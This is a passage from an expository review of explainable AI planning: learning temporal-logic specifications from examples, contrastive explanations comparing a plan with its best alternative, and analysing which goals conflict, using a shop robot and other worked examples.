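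The method is more convincing on a larger example, in which a self-driving car makes three hypothetical trips with 21 rules and 54 propositions. On each trip the car moves to the left lane and slows down, but the active rules give a different explanation each time, in a line or two. The car was turning left on the way to a petrol station on the first trip, merging at roadworks on the second, and reacting to a dangerously small gap to the vehicle in front on the third.

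Later work identifies the evidence behind a verdict. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) defines one kind of explanation as a smallest set of observations that guarantees the verdict, and another as a smallest set that would have to change to reverse it. In the muddy yard, "inside at step 3" is enough to guarantee F inside, and so is "inside at step 4", but reversing the verdict means changing both. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) develops both ideas for systems that respond continually to their surroundings. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches each part of a specification to the stretch of a run where it applied, and scores how well the agent did there.

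All of this describes how the behaviour relates to the rules. Brindise and Langbort treat the agent as a black box, so their method would give the same statuses for an agent that planned with the rules and for one that was never given them and followed them by chance. They suggest that future versions could use the agent's internals to take its intentions into account.

### Learning the formulas when nobody wrote them

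Many agents don't come with a written specification, and many users can't write one. The usual response is to learn a formula from examples of good and bad trajectories. The formula must be true of every good example and false of every bad one. Neider and Roy stress that it must also be as small as possible. Without the size condition the problem is trivial, because a long enough formula can list the differences between the examples.

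One common method uses a constraint solver to check whether any formula of size 1 fits the examples, then size 2, and so on, so the first formula it finds is always a smallest one. Other programs enumerate formulas directly, which is often faster. Neural networks can handle large and noisy datasets but can't guarantee that the formula fits. A method that looks only for the smallest formula can't learn from good examples alone, because the formula "true" fits them all. One remedy is to look for the most specific formula below a certain size.

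Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, use probabilities instead. Their model infers a task's formula from a teacher's demonstrations, and its likelihood follows what *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) calls the size principle. If two formulas both fit the demonstrations, the more restrictive one is more likely, since a teacher with a looser task in mind would probably have done something the stricter formula forbids. A later model of this kind, in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), recovered formulas with up to 90 per cent similarity to the true ones, including on a real table-setting task.

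Kim, Muise and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, look for formulas that separate two sets of plans. Their program, BayesLTL, uses seven templates, such as "p eventually happens" and "if p happens, q follows", and can join several instances of one template with "and". It scores a formula by multiplying a prior by a likelihood. The prior is higher for formulas with fewer parts, and for any templates or propositions the designer prefers. The likelihood contains a factor of 0.99 for each plan on the correct side and 0.01 for each plan on the wrong side, so one mislabelled plan doesn't rule out a good formula. The program samples 2,000 candidates, usually by adding or removing one part of the current formula.

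Kim and colleagues tested BayesLTL on six standard planning problems, using two sets of 20 plans and a hidden formula that was true of one set and false of the other. BayesLTL took less than five seconds, and its formulas classified an average of 94 to 100 per cent of the plans correctly. An exact learner often failed to finish within five minutes. When the researchers swapped a quarter of the plans between the sets, the formulas still classified more than 90 per cent of the original plans correctly.

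The same approach can help people state their own preferences. In Seimetz, Eifler and Hoffmann's *Learning Temporal Plan Preferences from Examples* (2021), the user labels plans as good or bad and the program returns every smallest formula that fits. The experiments used simulated users with hidden formulas and covered 1,284 pairs of a formula and a planning task. The best plan generator produced at least one good and one bad example for only 659 pairs. Where learning was possible, the program usually recovered formulas of size 2 or 3, or equivalents, but it succeeded less than a quarter of the time on larger ones. Performance improved greatly when half the example plans were good and half bad, but producing that balance required knowing the hidden formula.

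### When several formulas fit

Suppose you watch the shop robot without knowing its rules, and someone labels the plans "pick up, buy, leave" and "leave" as acceptable and "pick up, leave" as unacceptable. At least four formulas fit these labels. The last column shows what each formula implies about an unlabelled plan.

| Formula | In English | Pick up, put back, leave |
|---|---|---|
| G not(leftStore and holding and not bought) | never be outside with an unpaid item | allowed |
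| G(holding → F bought) | whenever holding the item, buy it sooner or later | forbidden |
| F holding → F bought | if it ever holds the item, it buys it at some point | forbidden |
| not X X leftStore | don't be outside exactly two steps after the start | allowed |

The fourth formula relies on a coincidence of timing. At step 2, the thief is outside, the paying customer is still at the till, and the robot that left immediately has already finished its trajectory. This formula is the smallest of the four, with four distinct sub-formulas against eight for the real rule, so a learner that looks for the smallest formula would choose it. It would also permit a robot to steal the item as long as the robot waited first.

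More labels help, especially on plans that separate rival formulas, as the plan in the last column separates the first formula from the second. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that looks for such cases. It lists all the formulas up to a set size that fit the labels so far, finds a trajectory on which two of them disagree and asks the user to label it. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. When the user labels "pick up, pick up, deliver" as a violation, the program can discard the weaker rule that a delivery must follow every pickup. In tests with simulated users, the program identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every rival. It started from ten labelled trajectories and needed about six more on average when it could ask about any sequence of events, even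 with millions of candidates. However, the experiments assumed that the program knew the size of the target formula to within one.

No number of labels can distinguish the second formula from the third in ShopWorld, because they differ only if "bought" can become false after being true, which can't happen there. Roy and Huang call such formulas equivalent relative to an environment. Seimetz and colleagues found similar cases by experiment. In one delivery task, the hidden preference was that a package is at some point in a certain truck or the truck reaches a certain location. The program returned only the part about the package, which was equivalent to the full preference for every plan in that task. If the road map changed, the two might no longer be equivalent.

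Rival formulas are common in practice. In the most extreme of Kim and colleagues' tests, BayesLTL returned an average of 114.5 different formulas that were almost perfectly accurate. They regard this variety as useful because a supervisor can choose the most interesting ones. BayesLTL also produced ten formulas that separated successful from unsuccessful air combat exercises, each with an accuracy of 0.96. One required that losses stay below 25 per cent and that nobody shoot at the strike aircraft, and another that losses stay below 25 per cent until weapon release. An expert found them consistent with the aim of the mission, but the expert's own formula combined different templates, so BayesLTL could not have produced it.

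Presenting a learned formula as the agent's reason is therefore a mistake. The formula is a hypothesis that fits the behaviour so far, and which hypothesis ranks highest depends partly on the learner. For example, the size principle favours stricter formulas, while the prior in BayesLTL favours formulas with fewer conditions. An explanation based on the wrong formula would be the kind of plausible after-the-fact story that Langley rejects. The objection is much weaker when people use learning to write a specification. If the user approves the formula and the planner then plans with it, the formula is the basis for the plan, however it was found.

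### Allowed plans and chosen plans

Even a handwritten specification that the planner actually used does not fully explain the plan. A formula divides trajectories into those that satisfy it and those that don't, and often many satisfy it. For instance, the ShopWorld robot without money picks the shortest of several plans that follow the rule, but neither formula mentions length.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, gives an example in which even plan length doesn't settle the choice. An agent has to cross a frozen lake to a goal, avoid the holes, and visit a reset square sometime after any visit to an activation square. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One visits the activation square and then the reset square, and the other avoids the activation square, so the reset rule never applies. Both satisfy the whole formula, but someone who is told only that the agent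 "satisfies the reset rule" may picture an agent that resets. Bacchiani's test is to ask whether the path would still satisfy the formula if resetting were impossible. The second path would, so it satisfies the reset rule only vacuously.

It is difficult to show that a rule influenced the behaviour of an agent that learns by trial and error. Weakening the rule and retraining the agent may not settle the question. Suppose the agent is rewarded for satisfying the rule, and some policy is certain to satisfy the original version. That policy also satisfies the weaker version, so it earns the maximum reward in both experiments. Any difference in behaviour between the two trained agents may then only reflect which of several equally good policies each happened to learn.

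A readable specification may be enough for a safety inspector who only needs to know that the robot never steals, and for that purpose the formula is better evidence than any account of the robot's choices. An owner who asks why the robot came home with nothing needs more than the specification. The goal F(leftStore and holding) can't explain a plan that fails to achieve it, and the rule against theft permits several such plans. Adding the priorities to the specification helps, because the owner can then see that the rule outranks the goal. But the owner still has to know that every alternative plan that achieves the goal breaks the rule when the robot has no money.

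## The view that a plan is justified by comparing it with the best alternative

On the second view of explanation, an agent justifies its plan to its owner by comparing it with the alternatives and showing that none would have met its specifications better.

People's questions seem to call for this kind of comparison. The psychologist Denis Hilton wrote in 1990 that every "why" question contains an implicit "rather than". *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) quotes his remark in support of its own system. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton to show what goes wrong when the alternative is left unstated. Asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than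 other places, but the person asking may have wanted to know why he robbed at all.

Knowing the foil also shortens the answer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) deals with agents that have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It uses a contrastive question to filter the full explanation, keeping only the parts relevant to the difference between the action and the foil.

Krarup and colleagues also collected questions from 15 people who watched videos of three plans. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why", and the researchers classified 151 (89.9 per cent) as contrastive questions about the plan. That figure is partly a result of how they classified the questions. In the most common type, with 75 questions, participants asked why the plan used a certain action, which the researchers read as "rather than not using it". If Hilton is right, almost any "why" question would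 count as contrastive on this reading. The participants also knew the planning model well, so they had little need to ask how things worked. Still, 35 questions were about why the plan used one action rather than a different one, and those seem to require a comparison.

There is also a logical argument for this view. A single comparison with the best alternative is enough to justify a plan, because if that alternative does no better, none of the others can. Listing the plan's merits doesn't justify it, since a rival plan might have more of them.

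### Answering "Why ψ?"

Kasenberg and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for the planner described earlier. The user asks "Why ψ?", where ψ is an LTL formula that describes some feature of the robot's trajectory. It can concern one action or the whole trip, as long as it is safe or co-safe. The algorithm has four parts:

1. Check that ψ is true of the actual trajectory. If it isn't, the question has a false premise, and the program returns evidence of that.
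2. Check that the robot could have made ψ false. The program runs the planner with "not ψ" as the only specification. If even the best plan fails to satisfy it, the answer is that the alternative was impossible.
3. Add "not ψ" to the robot's real specifications, one priority level above all of them, and plan again.
4. List the specifications that each of the two trajectories fails to satisfy, with evidence for each failure.

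The added formula in part 3 outranks everything else, including the rule against theft, so the planner will shoplift if there is no other way to make ψ false. This does no harm because the robot never carries out the hypothetical plan. Below the top level the original priorities still apply, so the result is the best of all the plans that make ψ false. (The equation for this step has "min" where the text describes the best trajectory.)

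The planner had already chosen the actual plan as the best overall, so we know before part 3 that the alternative won't beat it. The point of planning again is to find where the alternative falls short.

### The smallest sufficient evidence

The evidence is a set of pairs, each made up of a time step and a literal, which is an atomic proposition or its negation. For a trajectory τ that fails a formula φ, Kasenberg and colleagues define minimal evidence as the smallest set E that meets two conditions:

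- Every pair in E is true of τ.
- Every trajectory for which all the pairs in E are true also fails φ.

E is meant for a listener who understands φ perfectly but did not see what the robot did. It contains the fewest facts that would let this listener work out that the robot failed φ.

Suppose the robot has picked up the item, bought it and left, and its owner asks whether it ever left the shop with the item still on the shelf. The formula for this question, F(leftStore and onShelf), is false. Proving this requires evidence that rules out "leftStore and onShelf" at each of the four steps.

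| Step | Latest action | leftStore | onShelf | Fact that rules the step out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | false | true | not leftStore |
| 1 | pick up | false | false | either |
| 2 | buy | false | false | either |
| 3 | leave | true | false | not onShelf |

No single fact covers two steps, so the evidence needs four facts. There are two choices at step 1 and two at step 2, which gives four equally small sets.

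Four facts are still more than most owners would want. Someone who knows that the trajectory ends when the robot leaves needs only the fact that the item was not on the shelf at the last step. The definition doesn't use this kind of knowledge, because it considers every setting of the other propositions, including settings that can't occur in the shop. Kasenberg and colleagues leave adapting the evidence to what the listener knows for future work.

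Choosing the smallest number of facts can also hide important violations. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* gives the example of a delivery robot that must eventually serve every request and must charge at the step after its battery runs low. In a two-step run, the robot receives a request at each step, delivers nothing, and has a low battery at the second step. The low battery alone proves a violation, because there is no next step for charging. The evidence with the fewest facts would therefore include only the low battery and leave out the unserved requests.

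The paper uses a different definition, which accepts any sufficient set that would become insufficient if any fact were removed. "A request at the second step" and "no delivery at the second step" form such a set, so the missed delivery gets its own explanation. The drawback is that a violation can have many explanations. In tests on a log of sepsis cases, the program finished listing them for 220 violations and ran out of time on 624. Where it finished, the median violation had 24 sufficient sets, and one had 618. Giving each duty its own formula, as Kasenberg and colleagues do, avoids much of this problem because the program then looks for evidence on each formula separately.

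### Why the robot came home with nothing

The full algorithm can answer the question from the owner of the robot that had no money, "Why didn't the robot leave the store with the item?" In LTL, this is "Why G not(leftStore and holding)?"

The premise is true, because the robot left at once and never held anything. The alternative was possible, because the robot could have picked up the item and walked out. The program then plans again with "not ψ" at the top. Here "not ψ" is equivalent to F(leftStore and holding), which is the robot's own goal, so the effect is to promote the goal above the rule. The best plan is now "pick up, leave". The program returns two findings:

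- The actual trajectory fails the goal. The evidence is that the robot was not holding the item at step 0 or step 1.
- The alternative breaks the rule against shoplifting. The evidence is that at step 2 the robot is outside, is holding the item and has not bought it.

Since the rule outranks the goal, the actual plan is better, which the formulas alone could not show.

The method does less well if the owner asks why the robot didn't pick the item up. The formula is then G ¬holding, and the best alternative is to pick the item up, put it back and leave. Both trajectories fail the goal and keep the rule, so the two lists match and the comparison shows only a tie. The robot left the item alone because doing so saves two steps, but neither list includes this reason because length is not one of the LTL specifications. A full answer would have to report every criterion the planner used, including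 the tie-breaker.

### A conversation about two items

Kasenberg and colleagues connected the algorithm to a program that translates between English and an extended form of LTL that can also express "every item" and "some item". Their example is again the shop with the glasses and the watch, where the robot can afford only one item and buys the glasses. The example includes three questions, each of which gets a different type of answer.

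| Question | ψ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you buy anything? | for every item x, G not bought(x) | The premise is false: it bought the glasses. |
| Why didn't you buy everything? | for some item x, G not bought(x) | Buying everything was impossible. |
| Why didn't you leave the store while holding everything? | for some item x, G not(leftStore and holding(x)) | It could have done so, but only by breaking more important rules. |

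The last two answers differ because the robot is physically able to steal but not to pay with money it doesn't have.

The third row in the paper has "for every item", which must be a mistake. With that wording, ψ would mean that the robot left with nothing. This is false because the robot left with the glasses, so the program would stop after the first check and correct the user. ψ needs "some" instead, because the robot failed to leave with everything if there is some item it never left with.

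The program keeps the result in memory for follow-up questions. If the user asks how the robot would have left with everything, it replies that it would have picked up both items, bought the watch and left. When the user asks which rules it would have broken, it replies that it would have left with the glasses, which it had not bought. (The paper dates this theft to step 3, but the plan has four actions, so the robot leaves at step 4.)

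This alternative is fair. The robot could also have left with everything by stealing both items, but comparison with that plan would have made the actual plan look better than it is. The planner buys what it can and commits only one theft.

The answer is still a little odd, because in the alternative the robot steals the glasses, which it actually paid for. A person would probably have said, "I would have had to steal the watch." The two alternatives tie because they have the same length and involve one theft each, and the algorithm does not favour alternatives that resemble what really happened.

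### Foils as extra constraints

Krarup and colleagues also plan again under an extra condition, but they leave more of the judgement to the user. Their program turns a question into a constraint, adds the constraint to the planning model and gives the new model to an ordinary planner. VAL then checks the resulting plan against the original model, and the user sees the two plans side by side with the differences in colour.

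In a warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to store two pallets. In the original plan, Jerry carries both pallets, and the plan takes 20.003 time units. A user might ask why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, since he passes its shelf. The program changes the model so that Tom's loading of that pallet leaves a record, and it adds the record to the goals, so every valid plan must include the action. The new plan takes 23.502 time units, about 3.5 more than the original.

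The program handles seven types of question, about whether an action occurs, which action the plan uses in a given state, and when or in what order actions occur. This range is narrower than LTL allows, which keeps the planning problems manageable. Krarup and colleagues warn that compiling LTL constraints into a planning model can scale too badly for a live conversation. Users can combine constraints by asking one question after another. They may end up accepting the original plan, preferring a new one or rejecting them all, and the program cannot detect which.

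Planners can also satisfy a foil in a way that misses its point. If the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the new plan has him set it up and then carry on much as before, taking 23.004 time units in total. Krarup and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the action to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, which takes 29.003 time units, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4, picks it up again and takes it to its proper place. The set-up now formally contributes to the delivery, but it is still pointless. The shop robot that picks up the item only to put it back has the same problem. A constraint captures what the user said, but the planner may find an easy way to comply that the user would never have suggested.

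A longer plan is also weak evidence if the planner doesn't guarantee the best result, because the planner may have missed a better one. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this problem for systems that mix discrete actions with continuous change, such as cars and generators. The software also changes the model and plans again, but it then repeats the search with tighter and tighter limits to find the best plan that fits the user's suggestion. If the planner finds no plan, a separate analysis tries to prove that none exists within a set bound. The planner's failure alone doesn't show that the suggestion was impossible, because no algorithm can settle every planning problem for hybrid systems.

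Merhout and Inclezan's system, which schedules hospital nurses under 20 written policies, shows what can go wrong without such a proof. Each policy has a penalty for breaking it. Going against a nurse's preference adds 3 points. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus 1 for each missing nurse, so a night shift with one nurse instead of three adds 7. The penalties act as weights rather than strict priorities, so enough broken preferences can outweigh an understaffed shift.

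When a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has Saturday 3 February off, the program forbids that day off, draws up a new schedule and reports which policies it breaks. It replies that every possible schedule would then break policies, including one that requires Zelda's first day off to be a Saturday. This is a good explanation because the preference for a Saturday is clearly the reason.

Another user asks why Howard, who has no stated preferences, isn't on the day shift on 8 February. This time the solver can't finish its search, so the program stops it after five seconds and uses the latest rota it has found. That rota gives a nurse called Yanni a night shift instead of the day shift she prefers. The answer again begins with the claim that "all possible schedules" would violate policies, then adds that other schedules may violate different ones. But the search showed only that this rota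 goes against Yanni's preference, and did not rule out a schedule that violates no policies.

The nurse-rota answers also list only the policies that the alternative breaks. That justifies the actual rota only if it does better than the alternative, which the user can't tell from the answer. Kasenberg and colleagues avoid this problem by listing the failures of both the actual plan and the alternative.

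### Changing the facts instead of the plan

The comparisons so far have kept the situation fixed and changed what the agent does. A comparison can also keep the agent's way of deciding fixed and change the situation. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) does this for robots controlled by behaviour trees. A behaviour tree's leaves check conditions or carry out actions, and the nodes above them determine which leaves run and in what order. For example, a "fallback" node tries its branches from left to right until one succeeds.

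In one example, a robot shows a person a sequence of symbols to repeat from memory. The person gets it wrong, and the robot ends the exercise. A caregiver asks why it didn't show the sequence again instead. The answer is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

To find this answer, the program builds a causal model from the structure of the tree and the designers' knowledge of the environment. It restores the situation at the moment of the decision, changes one variable at a time and recalculates what the robot would have done. If the robot would have chosen the foil, the variable's real value counts as a reason. If no single change is enough, the program tries changing two variables at once, then three, up to a set limit. The caregiver can then ask why the frustration level was 0.8 to trace the causes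 further back.

The same kind of search in ShopWorld would pick out the robot's lack of money, because the robot would have brought the item home if it could have afforded it. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that "Why ψ?" can have this meaning and that their algorithm doesn't cover it.

Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, put "Why did you do this instead of that?" and "What if the state were different?" on the same rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Both belong on the highest of the three rungs, above noticing regularities and predicting the effects of an action, because they require the robot to imagine something that didn't happen. But the answers have different uses. If the answer to the second question shows that the robot was short of money, its owner can give it more next time, whereas if the answer to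 the first shows that the alternative was theft, the owner can see that the robot behaved well.

Only the second answer is a justification. From the first, the caregiver learns that a frustration level above 0.7 ends the exercise, but not why that threshold is sensible or what would have gone wrong if the robot had continued. If a programmer had mistakenly set the threshold to 0.07, Love and colleagues' method would report the consequences just as accurately, and nothing in the answer would show that the decision was bad.

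The changes don't have to be realistic either. Love and colleagues' causal model ensures that a change has realistic effects, but the change itself may be far-fetched. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* looks for changes without using a model of the environment. One of its remedies for the delivery robot is to deliver at the first step and have neither a request nor a low battery at the second. The delivery is the only one of these changes that the robot could simply have decided to make.

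### When outcomes depend on chance

The main technical objection to Kasenberg and colleagues' algorithm is that it works only in deterministic environments, because it compares the actual trajectory with a single alternative. Love and colleagues' method has a similar limit, since it assumes that the same node in the same state always gives the same result. These limits matter in practice because the same action can have different results, as when a robot slips or a payment fails.

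One solution is to compare what would probably happen under each plan. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes a method that simulates both the agent's policy and the one the user suggests, and can compare the most probable trajectory of each. This comparison is easy to follow but can give the wrong answer. The robot described earlier never buys anything because the bank cancels one payment in a thousand and the rule against leaving with unpaid items has strict priority. If its owner asks why it didn't buy the item, the most probable trajectory of buying achieves the goal and keeps the rule. Written as (goal, rule), buying scores (1, 0) and leaving empty-handed scores (0, 0), so the robot's plan looks like a mistake. The reason for the plan appears only in the average scores, which are (1, −0.001) for buying and (0, 0) for leaving.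 An explanation therefore has to compare the quantities that the planner compared, even if they are harder to understand.

Bad luck can also make the right plan look wrong. Suppose the designers accept a risk of one breach in a hundred trips, so the robot buys the item, and one day the payment fails. The actual trajectory scores (1, −1), while leaving at once would have scored (0, 0). Leaving looks better in this comparison, although buying was the right plan given what the planner knew. Kasenberg and colleagues identify this as a case they don't know how to explain.

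A natural way to defend a plan is to justify the choice rather than the outcome. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024) gives an example in which a robot searches a grid for a hidden target and can also visit a cell of interest. The user suggests a different policy. On one run, with the target in cell [5, 5], both policies find the target and the user's earns more reward. The explanation for still preferring the planner's policy is that, over all possible target locations, it finds the target about twice as often, and finding the target matters much more than visiting the cell of interest.

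This answer seems right in principle. But the user can't check it against the one run that took place, and a planner with badly wrong probabilities could give the same answer. It may also fail to satisfy people. In Kasenberg and colleagues' summary of Miller's findings from the social sciences, probabilities "probably don't matter" in explanations.

### Who justifies the ranking?

This kind of justification takes the specifications and their order for granted. In the two-item dialogue, the user finally asks how leaving with everything would have been worse, and the robot replies that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than not leaving with the watch. This reply only restates the ranking, so even someone who agrees that stealing is wrong, but wants to know why, will learn nothing from it.

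A defender of the view can reply that every justification stops somewhere, and that the designers should defend the ranking because they chose it.

The reply is stronger when the explanation shows how much each alternative gains and loses, as well as which one is best. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) compares the planner's policy with selected Pareto-optimal alternatives, meaning that no other policy improves on them in one respect without doing worse in another. For each alternative, the explanation quantifies what the user would gain and lose by switching. A user who would accept the trade then has a specific reason to ask for different weights. Because the numbers are expected values, the method also works when outcomes are uncertain.

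Krarup and colleagues' approach lets the user look at both plans and choose the slower one, rather than accept the planner's standard. They also describe an extension that checks whether each plan is permissible under a chosen moral principle, so the user can judge the plan by a standard the planner did not use. None of this shows that the ranking is correct, but it does make a bad ranking easier to notice, because its consequences appear in a plan that someone can see and dislike.

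### "It was impossible"

The least helpful answer in the ShopWorld dialogue is that the robot could not have bought everything. Kasenberg and colleagues admit that their algorithm does not identify what in the environment makes an alternative impossible. Krarup and colleagues also leave such cases unexplained. Their users see only that the planner has failed, and can try a different constraint.

An owner who is told "it was impossible" may want to know why. A search over facts, like the one for behaviour trees, could show that more money would have made both purchases possible. For hybrid systems, Sarwar's software looks for waypoints that any solution would have to pass through, uses them to break the problem into smaller ones and checks which of those can be solved. This shows the user which part of the way to the goal causes the failure.

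The owner may instead want to know which goals to give up. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that answers "Why is the task unsolvable?" with sets of goals that cannot all be achieved together, and "How can I make the task solvable?" with sets of goals to drop. In the shop, the glasses and the watch cannot both be bought, but the owner can have either one by giving up the other.

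## The view that people need to see which goals conflict

People often haven't decided what they want or how much each part of it matters, though both views so far assume that someone has. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a mission control centre where researchers from different fields must all be satisfied with one plan, and where some of the goals and preferences only emerge along the way. These researchers work out what they want partly by seeing what is possible. A planner with preset weights would choose for them, and an explanation based on those weights would justify a choice that none of them made. On the third view, an explanation should show people what they would have to give up to get each thing they ask for, and leave the choice to them.

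A single alternative plan is not enough to show which goals conflict. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, point out that a plan and its alternative may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the question. For example, the shop robot's alternative was to steal the glasses, but it could equally have stolen the watch. The owner needs to know that every plan for leaving with both items involves stealing. Eifler and colleagues therefore look for what all the plans that satisfy a request have in common.

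### Conflicts and corrections

Suppose a user has a list of goals that no plan can achieve in full. A goal here can be anything that a plan either satisfies or doesn't, including a rule or a preference. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* works with two kinds of set:

- A conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the others achievable.
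- A correction is a set of goals whose removal from the list makes the rest achievable, although putting any one of them back makes the list unachievable again.

In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both take up the evening, so the only conflict is {cooking, match}. The corrections are {cooking} and {match}, and shopping appears in neither. (The paper prints the conflict as two separate sets, {cooking} and {match}. That would mean that the parent could do neither, and the only correction would be to drop both.)

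You can work out the corrections from the conflicts. If the goals left on the list include a whole conflict, no plan can achieve them. Otherwise some plan can, because every unachievable set of goals contains at least one conflict. A correction therefore has to remove at least one goal from every conflict, without removing any it could have kept. A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with each of several other sets, so the corrections are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

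Now suppose there are three goals, A, B and C, and the conflicts are {A, B} and {B, C}.

| Goals dropped | Breaks up {A, B}? | Breaks up {B, C}? | Correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | no, because dropping B is enough |
| B and C | yes | yes | no, because dropping B is enough |
| A and C | yes | yes | yes |

The corrections are {B} and {A, C}. The second is larger, but it should still be listed because the user may care more about B than about A and C together. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) similarly argues that any planner that doesn't know which goals the user prefers should return a plan for each achievable set of goals to which no other goal can be added.

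### What one goal costs in others

Eifler and colleagues use the term "plan property" for anything that is true or false of a plan. One property entails another if every plan within the agent's budget that has the first also has the second. Such entailments are therefore facts about a particular task rather than laws of logic.

In an example from Eifler and colleagues, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages but not all three, so the three deliveries form a conflict. If the user asks why the plan doesn't deliver the first package, the answer is that doing so would mean giving up the second or the third. The same conflict gives the answer for either of the other packages, and for any two of the three. Eifler and colleagues prove that this works in general. For two sets of goals A and B, achieving all of A rules out achieving all of B, with no unnecessary goals in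 either set, exactly when A and B together form a conflict. A program that has found all the conflicts can therefore answer every question of this form.

Eifler and Hoffmann use a larger example, in which two trucks with three units of fuel each have five packages to deliver around a town. One package has priority, so every plan must deliver it. The user also has ten other wishes, some for deliveries and some for preferences, such as keeping the red truck off the road between the café and the packing station. The program finds ten conflicts. One is obvious, because the same package can't end up at both the post office and the packing station. A less obvious one is that if the red truck avoids that road, packages 0 and 2 can't travel in the same truck. Together, the conflicts mean that the user has to give up at least four of the ten wishes. The wish to deliver package 0 before package 1 isn't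 in any of the conflicts, so the user can keep it without giving up any other wish.

### How a program finds the conflicts

The direct method is to search over sets of goals. The program starts with the full set and uses an ordinary planner to check whether any plan achieves it. If none does, the program tries every set with one goal removed, and repeats this for each set that fails. A failing set is a conflict if it becomes achievable whichever goal is removed. The search can also start with no goals and add them one at a time, which tends to be quicker when only a few goals can be achieved together. In the worst case, the number of calls to the planner grows exponentially with the number of goals, and 20 goals have more than a million subsets.

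*Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) replaces these repeated calls with a single exploration of the states the agent can reach within its budget. One version records the largest sets of goals it has achieved and abandons any branch that can't add to the record. At the end, the conflicts are the minimal sets of goals that no recorded set contains. With the budget at a quarter of the cost of the best known plan, this version finished 1,189 of 1,517 benchmark problems within half an hour, compared with 1,026 for the best earlier method.

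The same paper extends the analysis to temporal goals over finite trajectories, such as "deliver package 0 before package 1". The program turns the formula into an automaton, much as Kasenberg and colleagues do, and builds it into the planning task. It also adds a fact that is true at the end of a plan only if the automaton has accepted the trajectory, so the planner can treat the formula as an ordinary goal. The automaton needs a failure state because the search has to continue after a plan has missed one of the user's wishes.

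In an example with two trucks, T0 and T1, a user asks why the plan doesn't deliver package P1 before P2. The answer is that doing so would require either loading P1 more than once or sending T1 along a road that the user wants it to avoid. In the tests, the analysis worked reasonably well for up to four or five temporal properties, and sometimes for more.

There may be an enormous number of conflicts to find, and better algorithms can't change that. Suppose an agent has 20 goals and can achieve any nine of them but never ten. Every set of ten goals is then a conflict, and there are 184,756 such sets. Even a few conflicts can have many corrections. Ten separate pairs of clashing goals are only ten conflicts, but they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corrections, one for each way of choosing which goal to drop from every pair.

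### Six questions and their answers

The 2026 system builds on this work. Its designers interviewed future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company and collected six types of question. The user first marks some goals as "enforced", meaning the plan must achieve them. The first two questions in the table apply when no plan can achieve all the enforced goals. The other four apply when there is a plan but it misses some goals the user asks about.

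| Question | Formal answer |
|---|---|
| Why is the task unsolvable? | All conflicts among the enforced goals |
| How can I make the task solvable? | All corrections for the enforced goals |
| Why are these goals not satisfied? | Take each conflict that contains only requested goals and goals the plan achieves. Delete the requested goals and keep the minimal sets that remain. |
| What if I enforce them? | The same sets, presented as what the user would lose |
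| Can I enforce them? | "Yes" if there are no such sets, otherwise "no" |
| How can I achieve them? | Take each correction that contains none of the requested goals. Delete the goals the plan already misses and keep the minimal sets that remain. |

Take the conflicts {A, B} and {B, C} again, with a plan that achieves A and C. If the user asks why it doesn't achieve B, both conflicts are relevant, and deleting B from them leaves {A} and {C}, which means that B conflicts with A and, separately, with C. If the user asks how to achieve B, the only correction without B is {A, C}, so the user has to give up both. The user has to deal with every set in a "why" answer, because each is an obstacle, but needs only one set from a "how" answer, because each is a complete remedy.

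If the "why" answer contains no sets, the plan could have included the requested goals without giving up any others. If it contains the empty set, the requested goals conflict with each other, and giving up other goals won't help.

The "can" question is the riskiest of the six because the system assumes that the user won't give up anything the plan already achieves. The designers chose this interpretation because the human planners they consulted answered the same way. But a parent who asks "Can I cook dinner?" and hears "It is not possible" may not realise that dinner is possible without the match. They would have learned this by asking the "how" question. The system can use language models to translate between these question types and everyday English. In a study with 131 participants, 66 used the language-model version and 65 chose from a fixed list of questions.

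### When a robot can't carry out its instructions

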